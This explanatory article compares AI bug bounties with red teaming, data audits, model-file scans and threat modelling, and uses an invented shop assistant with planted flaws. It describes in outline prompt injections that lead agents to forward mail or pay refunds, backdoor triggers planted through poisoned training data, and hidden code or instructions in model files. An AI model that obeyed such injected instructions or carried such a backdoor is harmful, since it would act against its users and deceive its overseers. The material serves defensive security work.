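# Which AI safety testing methods complement bug bounties, and what each one finds

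## What an AI bug bounty pays for and what it leaves out

A bug bounty is a standing offer by an organisation to pay outsiders who report flaws in its products. Software companies have offered bounties for many years, mostly through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which publish the rules, receive the reports and help sort them. AI developers now offer them too. OpenAI opened its first in April 2023, and *Introducing the Bug Bounty Program* describes it as a way to reward researchers who help keep the company's technology secure.

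Besides running bug bounties, developers commission red teams, which spend a limited time trying to make a system fail as an adversary would. They can also audit a model's training data or scan its files for harmful code. How much each method adds depends on what the bounty already covers, and the bounty's published rules determine much of that coverage in advance.

### From submission to repair

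Every bounty has a scope, which defines the products and kinds of flaw for which the company accepts reports. A researcher looks for a flaw within that scope and writes it up, ideally with a proof of concept, which is a set of steps or a short program that lets someone else reproduce the flaw. A triager, who works for the platform or the company, then checks whether the flaw is in scope, whether someone has already reported it, whether the steps work, and how much harm the flaw could cause. The triager grades its severity based on that potential harm, usually from low to critical, and the grade largely determines the payment. Engineers then repair the flaw.

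Bug bounties can set strict conditions. In an older version of its security bounty rules, from when rewards were capped at $20,000, OpenAI told researchers to test only with their own accounts. If they came across other people's data, they had to stop, report it at once and delete every copy. Only the first person to report a unique flaw got credit, and only if the report led to a change in code or configuration. Researchers had to keep the details confidential until OpenAI released them, which it aimed to do within 90 days. OpenAI offered safe harbour, a promise of legal protection for people who test within the rules.

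A vulnerability disclosure policy also lets outsiders report problems, often with some legal protection, but it doesn't pay them. It mainly collects problems that people happen to find, whereas a bounty gives them a reason to search.

### Where a flaw can sit, and two ways to attack

An AI product has parts that different people make at different times. The model learns from training data, which can be text, images or other material. Training turns this data into weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the model responds to an input. The developer stores the weights in a model file, which other people can download and load if the developer shares it. The product also includes ordinary software, such as accounts, databases, a web page, and filters that screen questions and answers. Many products also give the model tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a code editor,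 and a product that takes actions through such tools is called an agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting tools to models.

A customer can type into the web page and watch what the tools do, but normally cannot look at the training data or the weights.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections come up in nearly every set of AI bounty rules. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give output its developer has trained or filtered it to refuse, such as a role-play in which the model plays an unscrupulous chemist. A prompt injection is text from a third party that a model reads and follows as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, a web page might contain a hidden line telling any visiting agent to forward the user's mail to a stranger. Much of what companies will and won't pay for depends on whether the user is the attacker, as in a jailbreak, or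 the victim, as is usual in a prompt injection.

### What the published rules accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, compared the rules of 264 companies that build AI products. They chose the companies from the market research firm Gartner's lists in nine AI categories, then searched bounty platforms, company websites and search engines for any way for an outsider to report a flaw, which produced 168 documents. Forty-eight companies explicitly mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided the relevant text of their policies into 422 passages and coded each one by theme. To check the coding, two of them separately coded the same 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

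They found no reporting channel at 36% of the companies. Another 16% took reports without paying for them, 40% ran a bounty, and the remaining 21 companies gave only a contact address or something similar. Just 18% mentioned AI risks anywhere in their rules. Where a policy did name a kind of AI flaw, the researchers recorded whether it was in or out of scope:

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
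|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be closed to the attacker | 9 | 0 |
| Getting past authorisation (permission) checks | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying or stealing a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (planting training examples that make the model misbehave) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) | 1 | 6 |

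The numbers are small enough that one company changing its policy would alter several rows, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is wide. Piao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that companies pay for violations of familiar security goals, whatever the technique. If a prompt injection exposes a customer's files, for example, a company can accept it as a data leak without taking a position on prompt injection itself.

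In explaining their exclusions, eight companies cited too little demonstrable impact, and seven said the behaviour was normal for a language model. Five said the outputs do not reproduce reliably, four said the risk was low, and two said they had no direct way to fix the problem. Google argued against paying for jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the session of the person who attempts it and that full mitigation may be infeasible.

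Google's point about the user's own session is a good one when someone gets a chatbot to swear. It is much weaker when the output would help that person hurt someone else, as working instructions for a biological weapon would. OpenAI and Anthropic do now pay for jailbreaks in biology.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on press coverage, so it probably over-represents failures that journalists can see and under-represents security flaws that a company fixed quietly, though the gap would still be large after a generous correction for this.

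The survey covers policy changes only up to August 2025, and several important programmes are newer. The 18% is the share of companies whose policies mention AI, and the share willing to act on a report about an AI flaw is likely higher. For example, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code of their choice, although its policy did not mention AI.

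### Current programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's older rules excluded model behaviour because, the company said, safety problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Researchers could report jailbreaks and hallucinations through a feedback form, without pay. OpenAI partly relaxed this exclusion on 25 March 2026, when it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for harms that do not count as conventional security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The programme covers agents that an attacker hijacks through third-party text, agents that perform disallowed actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, leaks of proprietary information (including information about how its models reason), and ways to evade account bans or anti-automation controls. SecurityWeek reported a top reward of $7,500 at launch.

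OpenAI's announcement sets a minimum success rate of 50% for third-party hijacking attacks only. Under the wider rules, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, issues should be "consistently reproducible" and OpenAI should be able to address them through a clear set of steps. The 50% threshold makes triage easier, but it excludes attacks that would hurt people. For example, if hidden text on a web page hijacked 5% of the 1,000 agents that read it, about 50 users would be harmed, but the attack's success rate would be a tenth of the threshold.

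The public safety programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI pays for some of them privately. On 9 July 2026, it made a temporary biology bounty ongoing and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The jailbreak must defeat a fixed biosafety challenge. The programme covered GPT-5.6 from late July, with later models to follow. Researchers apply with their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted.

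Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs a similar programme through HackerOne. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as a technique that reliably draws out prohibited answers whatever the question, unlike a narrow jailbreak, which depends on the details of one prompt. Anthropic gives participants a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a version of its most advanced live model, together with its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter the model's inputs and outputs. It pays up to $35,000 for each new technique, with more detailed and accurate answers earning more. Participants may say that they took part, but they may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has dealt with it.

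The largest rewards are still for ordinary security flaws. OpenAI raised its security payments on 2 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, the base payment is now up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, with bonuses on top. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains that the bonuses multiply, with a factor of 1.30 for a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The advertised maximum of $171,925 on a base of $100,000 implies another factor of 1.15 for the most loyal researchers. According to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, that sum is OpenAI's illustration and nobody has yet received it. In another of OpenAI's examples, the payment for a flaw that lets an attacker take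 over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577.

The maximum reward for an exceptional security flaw is therefore about 23 times the maximum offered for a safety flaw at launch. A researcher motivated by money will look for account takeovers before looking for misbehaving agents.

### Does the safety bounty pay out?

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, criticizes OpenAI's safety bounty for rewarding only six reports since July 2025 and for paying an average of $250, the minimum, over the latest three months. It also objects that outsiders cannot see which reports the company accepted or rejected, or why.

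The dates conflict with OpenAI's account, which puts the public launch in March 2026. The earlier date may refer to a private phase, but the announcement doesn't mention one. The count of six is plausible but unconfirmed. A few days after the launch, Quinn found two rewarded reports on the programme's Bugcrowd page, with an average payment of $500, and 417 on the security bounty's page (*OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*). The security bounty had been running for almost three years by then, so the totals are weak evidence of which programme is more generous. The essay also wrongly applies the 50% rule to every safety report, and its description of the biology bounty predates the July changes.

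The essay's complaint about secrecy is more convincing. Anthropic awards its bounties at its sole discretion, OpenAI does the same for partial successes in biology, and the non-disclosure agreements stop researchers from comparing cases in public. The essay suggests that developers publish examples of accepted and rejected reports with reasons. This would carry little risk for most safety flaws, but more for jailbreaks that expose dangerous biology.

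OpenAI says the programme's scope is narrow because it exists to reward bug fixes and cannot reward requests for general improvements to a product. This reasoning has some merit. Once a company fixes a faulty permission check, further reports of it are duplicates. But thousands of wordings may exploit a model's weakness to role-play, and a company that paid for each would pay for the same weakness repeatedly. Paying only for universal jailbreaks is one way to avoid this, since it rewards the technique rather than individual prompts. The essay replies that a terrorist group would need only one jailbreak to work once. That seems right for the most dangerous subjects, to the extent that the model can help such a group, and it supports a lower bar for those subjects only.

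### AI-assisted reports and the triage queue

A wide scope also requires more triage, which became the industry's main worry in 2026. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, Lee (2026), who heads operations at HackerOne, dates the change to February, when more capable AI models and tools arrived. HackerOne received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The surge was more abrupt at Bugcrowd, which reported in March that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. Wordfence, which runs a bounty for flaws in WordPress websites, asks submitters whether AI helped them. *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (Wordfence, 2026) reports that the share who said yes rose from 16% in late 2025 to about 66% by the following spring.

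Report quality held steady on HackerOne but fell on the Russian platform Standoff Bug Bounty. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, HackerOne co-founder Alex Rice counted 46,947 submissions in March 2026, up 76% in a year, with the valid share steady at about a quarter. On those figures, the number of reports that triagers had to reject grew from roughly 20,000 to 35,000 a month. Standoff accepted 4,700 of the 18,400 reports it received in the first nine months of 2026, or about 26%, according to Kommersant's *Баги от ума*, whose figures for 2025 imply a rate of at least 39%. Both platforms still confirmed more flaws than before.

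Bugcrowd traced its low-quality reports to several sources. Some came from beginners who ran AI agents without checking the results, and some from automated pipelines that sent near-identical text in bulk. Others came from security firms that sent thin reports from many accounts, apparently to train their own AI systems on Bugcrowd's decisions to accept or reject each one.

In *Needle problem?*, the security specialist Casey Ellis (2026) argues that triage teams designed their queues never to miss anything, which made sense when reports took effort to write. AI has removed almost all the effort of sending a report, but it has not reduced the effort of reading one properly by as much. Genuine reports then wait behind the rest, and in a later post Bugcrowd listed delayed validation of legitimate findings among the effects.

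The platforms have responded with identity checks and limits on how many reports a weak performer can have open at once. They also use AI to process reports. HackerOne's agents now handle close to half of all reports, closing obvious spam and duplicates, and Lee says they match or beat human analysts on these simpler verdicts. Ng (2026) reports in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that HackenProof, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, told customers that AI handles 70% of its triage without a human. Both companies are describing a service they sell, and neither has published the most important figure here, the number of real flaws its AI wrongly closed. HackerOne sends a closed report back to a person if the researcher comments on it.

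Some bounty owners have cut back. GitHub (2026), which hosts software projects, now pays $10,000 for a critical flaw in its public programme and at least $30,000 in its invitation-only one, and it allows researchers without a track record up to four initial submissions. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, closed their bounty in January. Intel dropped cash rewards in September, and Google paused reports on its open-source code in October. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid for flaws in shared software since 2012, stopped taking submissions for a different reason. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports HackerOne's explanation that flaws were being found faster than they could be fixed.

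Most of this concerns ordinary software, but the new filters may be more likely to reject reports of flaws in a model's behaviour than reports of flaws in code. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* proposes that a report should take up human attention only if it includes a reproducible proof of concept or a machine can validate it. A report of a broken permission check easily meets that standard, but a report of an agent that leaks private data in three conversations out of ten may not, and its finder has to persuade someone to run the conversation many times.

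In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague reports that the number of HackerOne programmes with AI products in scope doubled in two years, while valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose by 222%. She expects bounties to fall for routine findings but stay steady for flaws that require an understanding of the business.

### Limits that a better bounty would not remove

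A bug bounty would miss some flaws even if the company widened its scope, paid more and triaged faster, partly because of when the testing happens. OpenAI's safety bounty covers flaws in active products, and Anthropic's mainly covers deployed systems, so customers can encounter a flaw as soon as researchers can. In addition to its main programme, Anthropic sometimes invites participants to attack filters it has not yet launched.

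Access is a harder limit. Most participants have only black-box access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs but not inspect the weights or the model's internal activity. Six of the seven policies that mention data poisoning put it in scope, but an outsider who cannot see the training data has little chance of finding the poisoned examples. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present, are the hardest to find. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion candidates, and the model behaves normally for all but one. Some programmes allow more access. Piao and colleagues counted four mentions of source code or model files as permitted targets among the nine companies they found most supportive of AI reports.

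Bounties also reward faults that one person can demonstrate to another. Suppose a model that screens job applications marks women down slightly. No single rejection proves the bias, since any one applicant might have been rejected for other reasons, so somebody has to compare thousands of decisions to show it. Such a bias often has no discrete fix either, which is another reason it would be excluded under rules like OpenAI's. Skyscanner, a travel search company, does give researchers a sample query for testing its AI for bias, but few companies do the same.

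When a bounty produces no reports of some kind of flaw, the company does not know how hard anyone looked. Suppose each serious attempt independently has a 1% chance of finding a certain flaw. The chance that every attempt misses it is about 82% after 20 attempts (0.99 to the power of 20), but below 1% after 500. A company that receives no reports cannot easily tell these cases apart. It can count the queries in its logs, but it cannot easily tell which came from people looking for that flaw, and researchers have no reason to report unsuccessful attempts. The forum essay faces the same difficulty in interpreting its six paid reports. It suggests that the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust, but concedes that too few people may have been looking or that OpenAI may have been too strict about what counts.

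## Using a threat model to decide what to test

To decide which methods should supplement its bounty, a company first needs a list of what could go wrong and where. Security teams draw up this list by writing a threat model, which describes what an organisation wants to protect, who might harm it, and by which routes. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) describes the goal as identifying the threats to a system, assessing their risk, proposing countermeasures and following up on them. It takes four guiding questions from Adam Shostack, author of a well-known textbook on the subject: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job.

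Threat modelling is an analysis that doesn't require running the system. Analysts work from diagrams and documents, often before anyone has built it. A typical entry is that a downloaded model file could contain malicious code. That is a reasonable concern about any file from an unknown source, but someone has to inspect the particular file to find out whether it does. The length of a threat model is therefore not evidence of how safe a system is.

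### A shop assistant with six planted flaws

Take an invented online shop. It downloads an open-weight model, which is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to use. It then fine-tunes the model, meaning that it trains it a little further, on customer-service transcripts that it partly bought from a data broker and partly scraped from the web. It connects the model to a tool that pays refunds, lets it read incoming email, and opens it to customers. Suppose that someone has planted six flaws in this system, so that it is possible to check which methods find them:

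- The model file contains code that runs when the shop loads it.
- A few hundred poisoned documents among the transcripts have created a trigger phrase that changes the model's behaviour.
- Refund decisions lean on the customer's postcode.
- Errors become more common when messages are misspelt or conversations are very long.
- An email can contain text that makes the agent pay a refund.
- A customer account can read other customers' chats.

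The shop's analysts know none of this. They have only the design of the system.

### From a diagram to a list of tests

They begin by drawing a data flow diagram, which shows the people and companies outside the system, the programs that process data, the places that store it, and the paths it takes between them. They then mark every point where data passes from someone the shop does not control to something the shop relies on. There are at least four: the model file from its publisher, the transcripts from the broker and the web, the customers' messages, and email from anyone. The model file and the transcripts arrive before launch, so an analyst who starts the diagram with the finished chat window will leave them out and miss the first two flaws on the list.

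The threat model next lists the assets and the people who might harm them. The shop wants to protect its money, its servers, its customers' chats and the fair treatment of its customers. Its adversaries include fraudsters and anyone who can alter the transcripts, but some harm happens without an adversary. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme that Microsoft's AI red team uses, in which each case has a system, an actor, the actor's techniques, a weakness and an impact. The actor may be a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident.

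Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend choosing an impact first and then working back to what could cause it, because this is more likely to produce findings that matter in the real world. For example, a false claim in the chat, a stolen staff account or an instruction hidden in an email could each lead to a refund for someone who isn't owed one. They describe a similar prompt injection, in which a scammer's message makes an assistant that summarises email show the user a malicious link. The attack works because language models often fail to separate their instructions from the data they read.

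Ranking threats usually means multiplying a guess at how often each will happen by a guess at what it would cost. Suppose fraudsters send the shop 1,000 malicious emails a month, 2% of them work, and each success costs $80. The loss is $19,200 a year. Suppose also that hostile code in the model file would cost $2 million and has a one in 500 chance of occurring each year. The expected loss is then $4,000 a year, so email ranks first. If the chance is one in 50, the expected loss is $40,000 and the order reverses. Nobody at the shop has good grounds for choosing between the two odds, so the ranking is a better guide to what to test first than to what to leave out.

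The timing of the ranking also seems to matter. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, an industrial case study by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), participants who considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it to the end. The second group found more medium and low-priority threats and finished early. The comparison is small, but the result is what one would expect if people run out of time or patience partway through a long list.

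Finally, the analysts assign each route to a method that can test it. The shop would scan the model file for code, audit where the transcripts came from and who could alter them, and commission a red team to attack the agent by email. Stress tests, which measure how well a system holds up under unusual conditions, would cover misspelt messages and long conversations. An explainability audit, which examines why a model gives its outputs, could show what drives the refund decisions. The bug bounty can cover access to other people's chats, because an outsider with two accounts can demonstrate the flaw.

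### What the main catalogues prompt an analyst to list

Few analysts start from a blank page. STRIDE, which Microsoft developed, names six classes of software threat. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, define them as follows:

- spoofing, or impersonating a legitimate user or program
- tampering with data or other resources
- repudiation, when someone can deny having done something
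- information disclosure
- denial of service, which makes a resource unavailable to its users
- elevation of privilege, or gaining access that the system should refuse

The analyst matches each part of the diagram with the threat classes that apply to it. For example, an outside user can be spoofed or can repudiate an action, while a running program is open to all six classes. Each match has a checklist of more specific threats.

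MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE bases it on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups, and models it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. The July 2026 release (MITRE, 2026) lists 16 tactics, which are attackers' aims, such as gaining access or stealing data, and specific techniques for achieving them. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a maturity grade for each technique. "Feasible" means that researchers have made the technique work, "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "Realized" means that real attackers have used it. Hiding malware in a model file and poisoning training data are both graded Realized, while running up a victim's bill with very long or demanding queries is only Feasible. The grades help with ranking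 attacks, but they don't measure how often each one happens.

OWASP, a web security non-profit, publishes shorter lists that developers can work through in an afternoon. Its 2025 list for language-model applications includes prompt injection, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than its task needs. A separate list for agents adds goal hijacking and tool misuse. The taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the American standards institute, is closer to a scientific vocabulary. Its 2025 edition sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities and by the stage of the model's life when they happen, which helps separate attacks on training from attacks on a finished product.

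The table compares what the shop's analysts would write down using each of the four. "Partly" means that an entry points to the right area but doesn't describe the flaw. "If deliberate" means that an entry covers the same failure only when an attacker causes it.

| Planted flaw | STRIDE | ATLAS | OWASP lists | NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the model file | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
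| Trigger phrase from poisoned documents | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refunds that lean on postcode | No | If deliberate | If deliberate | If deliberate |
| Errors on misspelt or very long input | No | If deliberate | Partly | If deliberate |
| Email that makes the agent pay | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Account that reads others' chats | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |

STRIDE only partly covers the email attack because its classes do not suggest that text can act as an instruction. An analyst might mark incoming email as open to tampering and propose encryption, which would deliver the fraudster's message unchanged. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) tries to close this gap by reinterpreting the six classes for language models and cross-referencing them to the OWASP categories.

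Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, ran Microsoft's STRIDE-based tool on the design of VulnBank, a practice banking application with 63 known vulnerabilities. The threats the tool identified covered every flaw in session management and client-side code, but none of the 10 in the bank's AI customer support.

ATLAS covers the chat flaw less well. It has entries for attackers who abuse existing accounts and who search databases, but the mistake here is a missing permission check in ordinary software. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers exploit the weakest part of a system, whether or not it involves AI, and that AI red teams should adopt the structured threat modelling used in cybersecurity. They also present the opposing view, that AI is fundamentally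 different from other software and that borrowed procedures would impose the wrong structure on a young field. The shop's flaws support Sinha and colleagues' argument on this point, since neither a software catalogue nor an AI catalogue alone describes both the email and the missing check.

None of the catalogues leads an analyst to the postcode problem if nobody introduced it deliberately. ATLAS mentions biased behaviour as a result of poisoned data, but a model can also learn such a bias from honest transcripts. STRIDE's denial-of-service category covers the assistant's availability, so it excludes an assistant that answers promptly but wrongly. An analyst who works back from impacts, by writing down "a customer is wrongly refused a refund" and asking who this would happen to and when, has a fair chance of finding the problems with both postcodes and misspelt messages.

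### How complete and consistent threat models are

Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, found no agreed benchmark for judging threat models. The available studies use different measures, and their results differ accordingly.

Scandariato and colleagues observed 57 master's students over three years of a university course. In the first two years, ten teams applied STRIDE to a digital newspaper system, working from about 50 pages of documentation. On average, a team spent 25 hours, found 21 correct threats, listed 5 incorrect ones and missed 39. Average precision (the share of listed threats that were correct) was 81%, and average recall (the share of applicable threats that a team found) was 36%. In the third year, when the system had more security features, recall fell to 31%.

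The teams' results also varied widely, partly because they chose different parts of the system. Even the three teams that analysed the same part found 15, 38 and 53 correct threats and missed 45, 22 and 2, respectively. The team that found 53 also listed 15 incorrect threats, the most of any team. Time spent did not explain the number of correct threats. The students rated the work as easy or of normal difficulty, and the researchers thought they did not realise how much they had missed. Experienced analysts would probably do better, although the study can't show by how much.

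AI-drafted threat models look far more complete in the test by Adamov and colleagues, who compared Microsoft's tool with their own. Their tool, also called ThreMoLIA, used OpenAI's GPT-5. Both tools received only diagrams and descriptions of VulnBank and of a second practice application with seven vulnerabilities. An expert then judged whether any listed threat matched each known flaw. The AI tool's best results covered 65 of the 70 flaws, including all 10 in the AI customer support, while Microsoft's tool covered 39.

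This measure favors tools that list many threats, however, because the researchers did not count false alarms. A tool that listed every conceivable threat would have scored 100%. The researchers also used the AI tool's best configuration, and GPT-5 may have seen the practice applications in training, although they renamed both to reduce that risk. Given different amounts of documentation, the AI tool covered 54 and 52 of VulnBank's flaws, and the two outputs merged covered 58. If merging simply pooled the lists, the first had six flaws missing from the second, which had four missing from the first. Running such a tool several times is cheap and seems worthwhile.

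*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) was much less favourable. It compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with the work of human novices and experts on two systems that use biometric login. The tools performed poorly overall, and worst on the threats that experts had raised. A likely reason for the difference is that practice applications are full of textbook flaws, which appear many times in a language model's training data, whereas experts notice what is odd about a particular system. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reported results in between. It tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats, and found that they produced some plausible threats missing from the answer list but lacked experts' depth and reliability. The models named in these studies all date from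 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Some evaluations can't show whether a tool missed important threats, because the judges may not notice the gaps either. Eight experts mostly agreed that Auspex, an AI assistant for threat modelling, produced clear scenarios and improved their work (*Auspex* (2025)), but a clear document gives its reader little sign of what is missing. In *ThreatForest* (2026), a panel of AI raters scored the system's output, and a further AI verifier could only lower the scores. The verifier makes overly generous scores less likely, but it doesn't help with threats that both the writer and the raters overlooked. Such shared blind spots are a real possibility when they all run on the same model, and the paper acknowledges this risk.

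### Threats that nobody imagined

A threat model can leave gaps in testing because it contains only the threats its authors can imagine. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat* (2024) notes that threat analysis doesn't guarantee completeness. An attacker can try something that isn't on the list.

The student teams, however, missed threats that were already known. They overlooked about two thirds of those covered by the checklists in the STRIDE handbook. Assumptions also lead to omissions. An analyst who assumes that a reputable publisher's model file is safe will rule out the threat of hidden code. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) found in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* that analysts in practice leave such assumptions implicit. Writing them down takes little effort and lets the shop check the ones it can't justify.

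Other people keep finding new threats, which can then be added to the threat model. If a bounty hunter obtains a refund by an unlisted route, the shop can list it and look for similar routes elsewhere. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's red team also explores unfamiliar capabilities, such as a model's power to persuade, and helps define new categories of harm. Shared catalogues of threats grow in the same way. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with 16 companies helped add or update more than 45 techniques and 20 case studies, and that ATLAS moved to monthly releases.

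On 31 July 2026 MITRE added a technique to ATLAS that matters to the shop. Some model files include a template that assembles the text the model receives, and an attacker can alter it to insert hidden instructions without changing the weights. If the shop had used ATLAS to write a threat model that spring, it would probably have listed malicious code in the file but missed this attack.

Shared catalogues such as ATLAS often add an attack after somebody has already suffered it. ATLAS's entry on poisoned agent tools, for instance, cites a malicious MCP server that had already stolen users' private data. A bounty's rules also limit what it can add to a threat model. A company that bases its bounty's scope on its own threat model will mostly receive reports of things it had already thought of, and confidentiality rules like those in Anthropic's and OpenAI's jailbreak programmes can keep a discovery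 out of the shared catalogues. A company would do well to accept any report that shows real harm, whatever the technique, and to leave its red team some time for attacks that are not in its threat model.

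## What it means for two testing methods to complement each other

The shop's analysts assigned each threat to the method best suited to test it. Whether a second method is worth paying for depends more on how many flaws it finds that the first would have missed than on how many it finds in total.

One method complements another if it finds flaws the other tends to miss, without costing too much or raising too many false alarms (reports of flaws that aren't there). A substitute finds the same flaws more cheaply, so it makes sense to use it instead of the original method but not alongside it. Repetition means running the same search again, which can still find something new if the search involves luck. For a company with a bug bounty, a tool that types known jailbreaks into the chat window is mostly a substitute for what bounty hunters already do, and paying the hunters more is mostly repetition.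 A scan of the model file is a complement, because customers never see the file.

### The chance that both methods miss

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) model this mathematically in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. They start from the premise that a method finds some flaws more easily than others. Let a(x) be the probability that method A misses flaw x, and b(x) the probability that method B misses it. A's overall miss rate is the average of a(x) over all flaws, weighted by how common each flaw is.

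Suppose that for any particular flaw the two searches are independent, so that A's failure to find it doesn't affect B's chances. Both then miss flaw x with probability a(x)b(x). For a flaw picked at random, the chance that both miss it is:

average of a(x)b(x) = (average of a(x)) × (average of b(x)) + covariance of a(x) and b(x)

The covariance is positive if flaws that are hard for A to find tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Multiplying the two overall miss rates gives the correct rate at which both methods miss a flaw only when the covariance is zero. The same equation works if each flaw is weighted by how often it makes the program fail, which is closer to what a company cares about than the number of flaws.

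Suppose there are two equally common types of flaw, and method A misses 10% of type one and 90% of type two, which is half of all flaws. If method B has the same weaknesses, together they miss 1% of type one and 81% of type two, or 41% of all flaws. If B has the opposite weaknesses, together they miss only 9% of each type. B misses half of all flaws in either case, so multiplying the two methods' average miss rates would give an estimate of 25% both times.

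Running A twice also leaves 41% of flaws unfound, so a different method with the same weaknesses is no better than repetition. One run each of two opposite methods leaves 9%, and it would take 17 runs of A to get below that. Littlewood and colleagues prove that repetition always does worse than multiplying the miss rates would suggest, unless every flaw is equally hard to find. This is because the flaws missed by the first run are disproportionately the hard ones. For a scanner that gives the same output every time, a(x) is either 0 or 1, and a second run finds nothing new.

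The earlier example of 500 bounty attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, was about a single flaw. Suppose instead that there are many flaws, and that each attempt has a 2% chance of finding any given flaw in one half of them and no chance of finding those in the other half, perhaps because those flaws are in the training data. The average chance is still 1%, but 500 attempts leave about half of the flaws undiscovered.

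Higher rewards do attract more searching. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examines Google's decision in July 2024 to raise its top rewards by about 200%. Over the next six months, the programme received about 37% more vulnerabilities a month, including more high-value ones. The evidence that the higher rewards caused the rise in the total was inconclusive. Part of the increase came from a few very productive newcomers, who may search differently from the regulars, so a bigger bounty can add more than repeated searches. But newcomers to the shop's bounty would still have no access to the shop's transcripts.

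Shared assumptions raise the covariance. If a red team and a group of stress testers both work from a threat model that omits the model file, both will miss the code in it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies similar reasoning to alignment techniques, which are meant to make a model safe rather than test it. It compares seven techniques on seven ways of failing and points out that if all the techniques failed under the same conditions, using several would give no extra protection.

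### Planted faults in railway software

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the model with an older experiment on computer science students. After exclusions, 27 students checked code by reading it and 36 tested the running program. They worked on two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults taken from real projects. In the second program, 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers missed another.

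From these rates the researchers calculated what different pairs of searches would miss:

| Expected share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One test | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checks | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two tests | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One check and one test | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One check and one test, by multiplying averages | 19.4% | 21.7% |

A check plus a test was the best pair for both programs. In Program 1 the covariance was slightly positive, so two methods can be worth combining even if their weaknesses overlap a little.

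Mixing two methods isn't always better than running one of them twice, though. If A misses 10% of every type of flaw and B misses 60%, two runs of A miss 1%, while one run of each misses 6%. Littlewood and colleagues prove that mixing them is better when two runs of A would do as well as two runs of B. When one method is clearly better, testers have to measure whether mixing helps.

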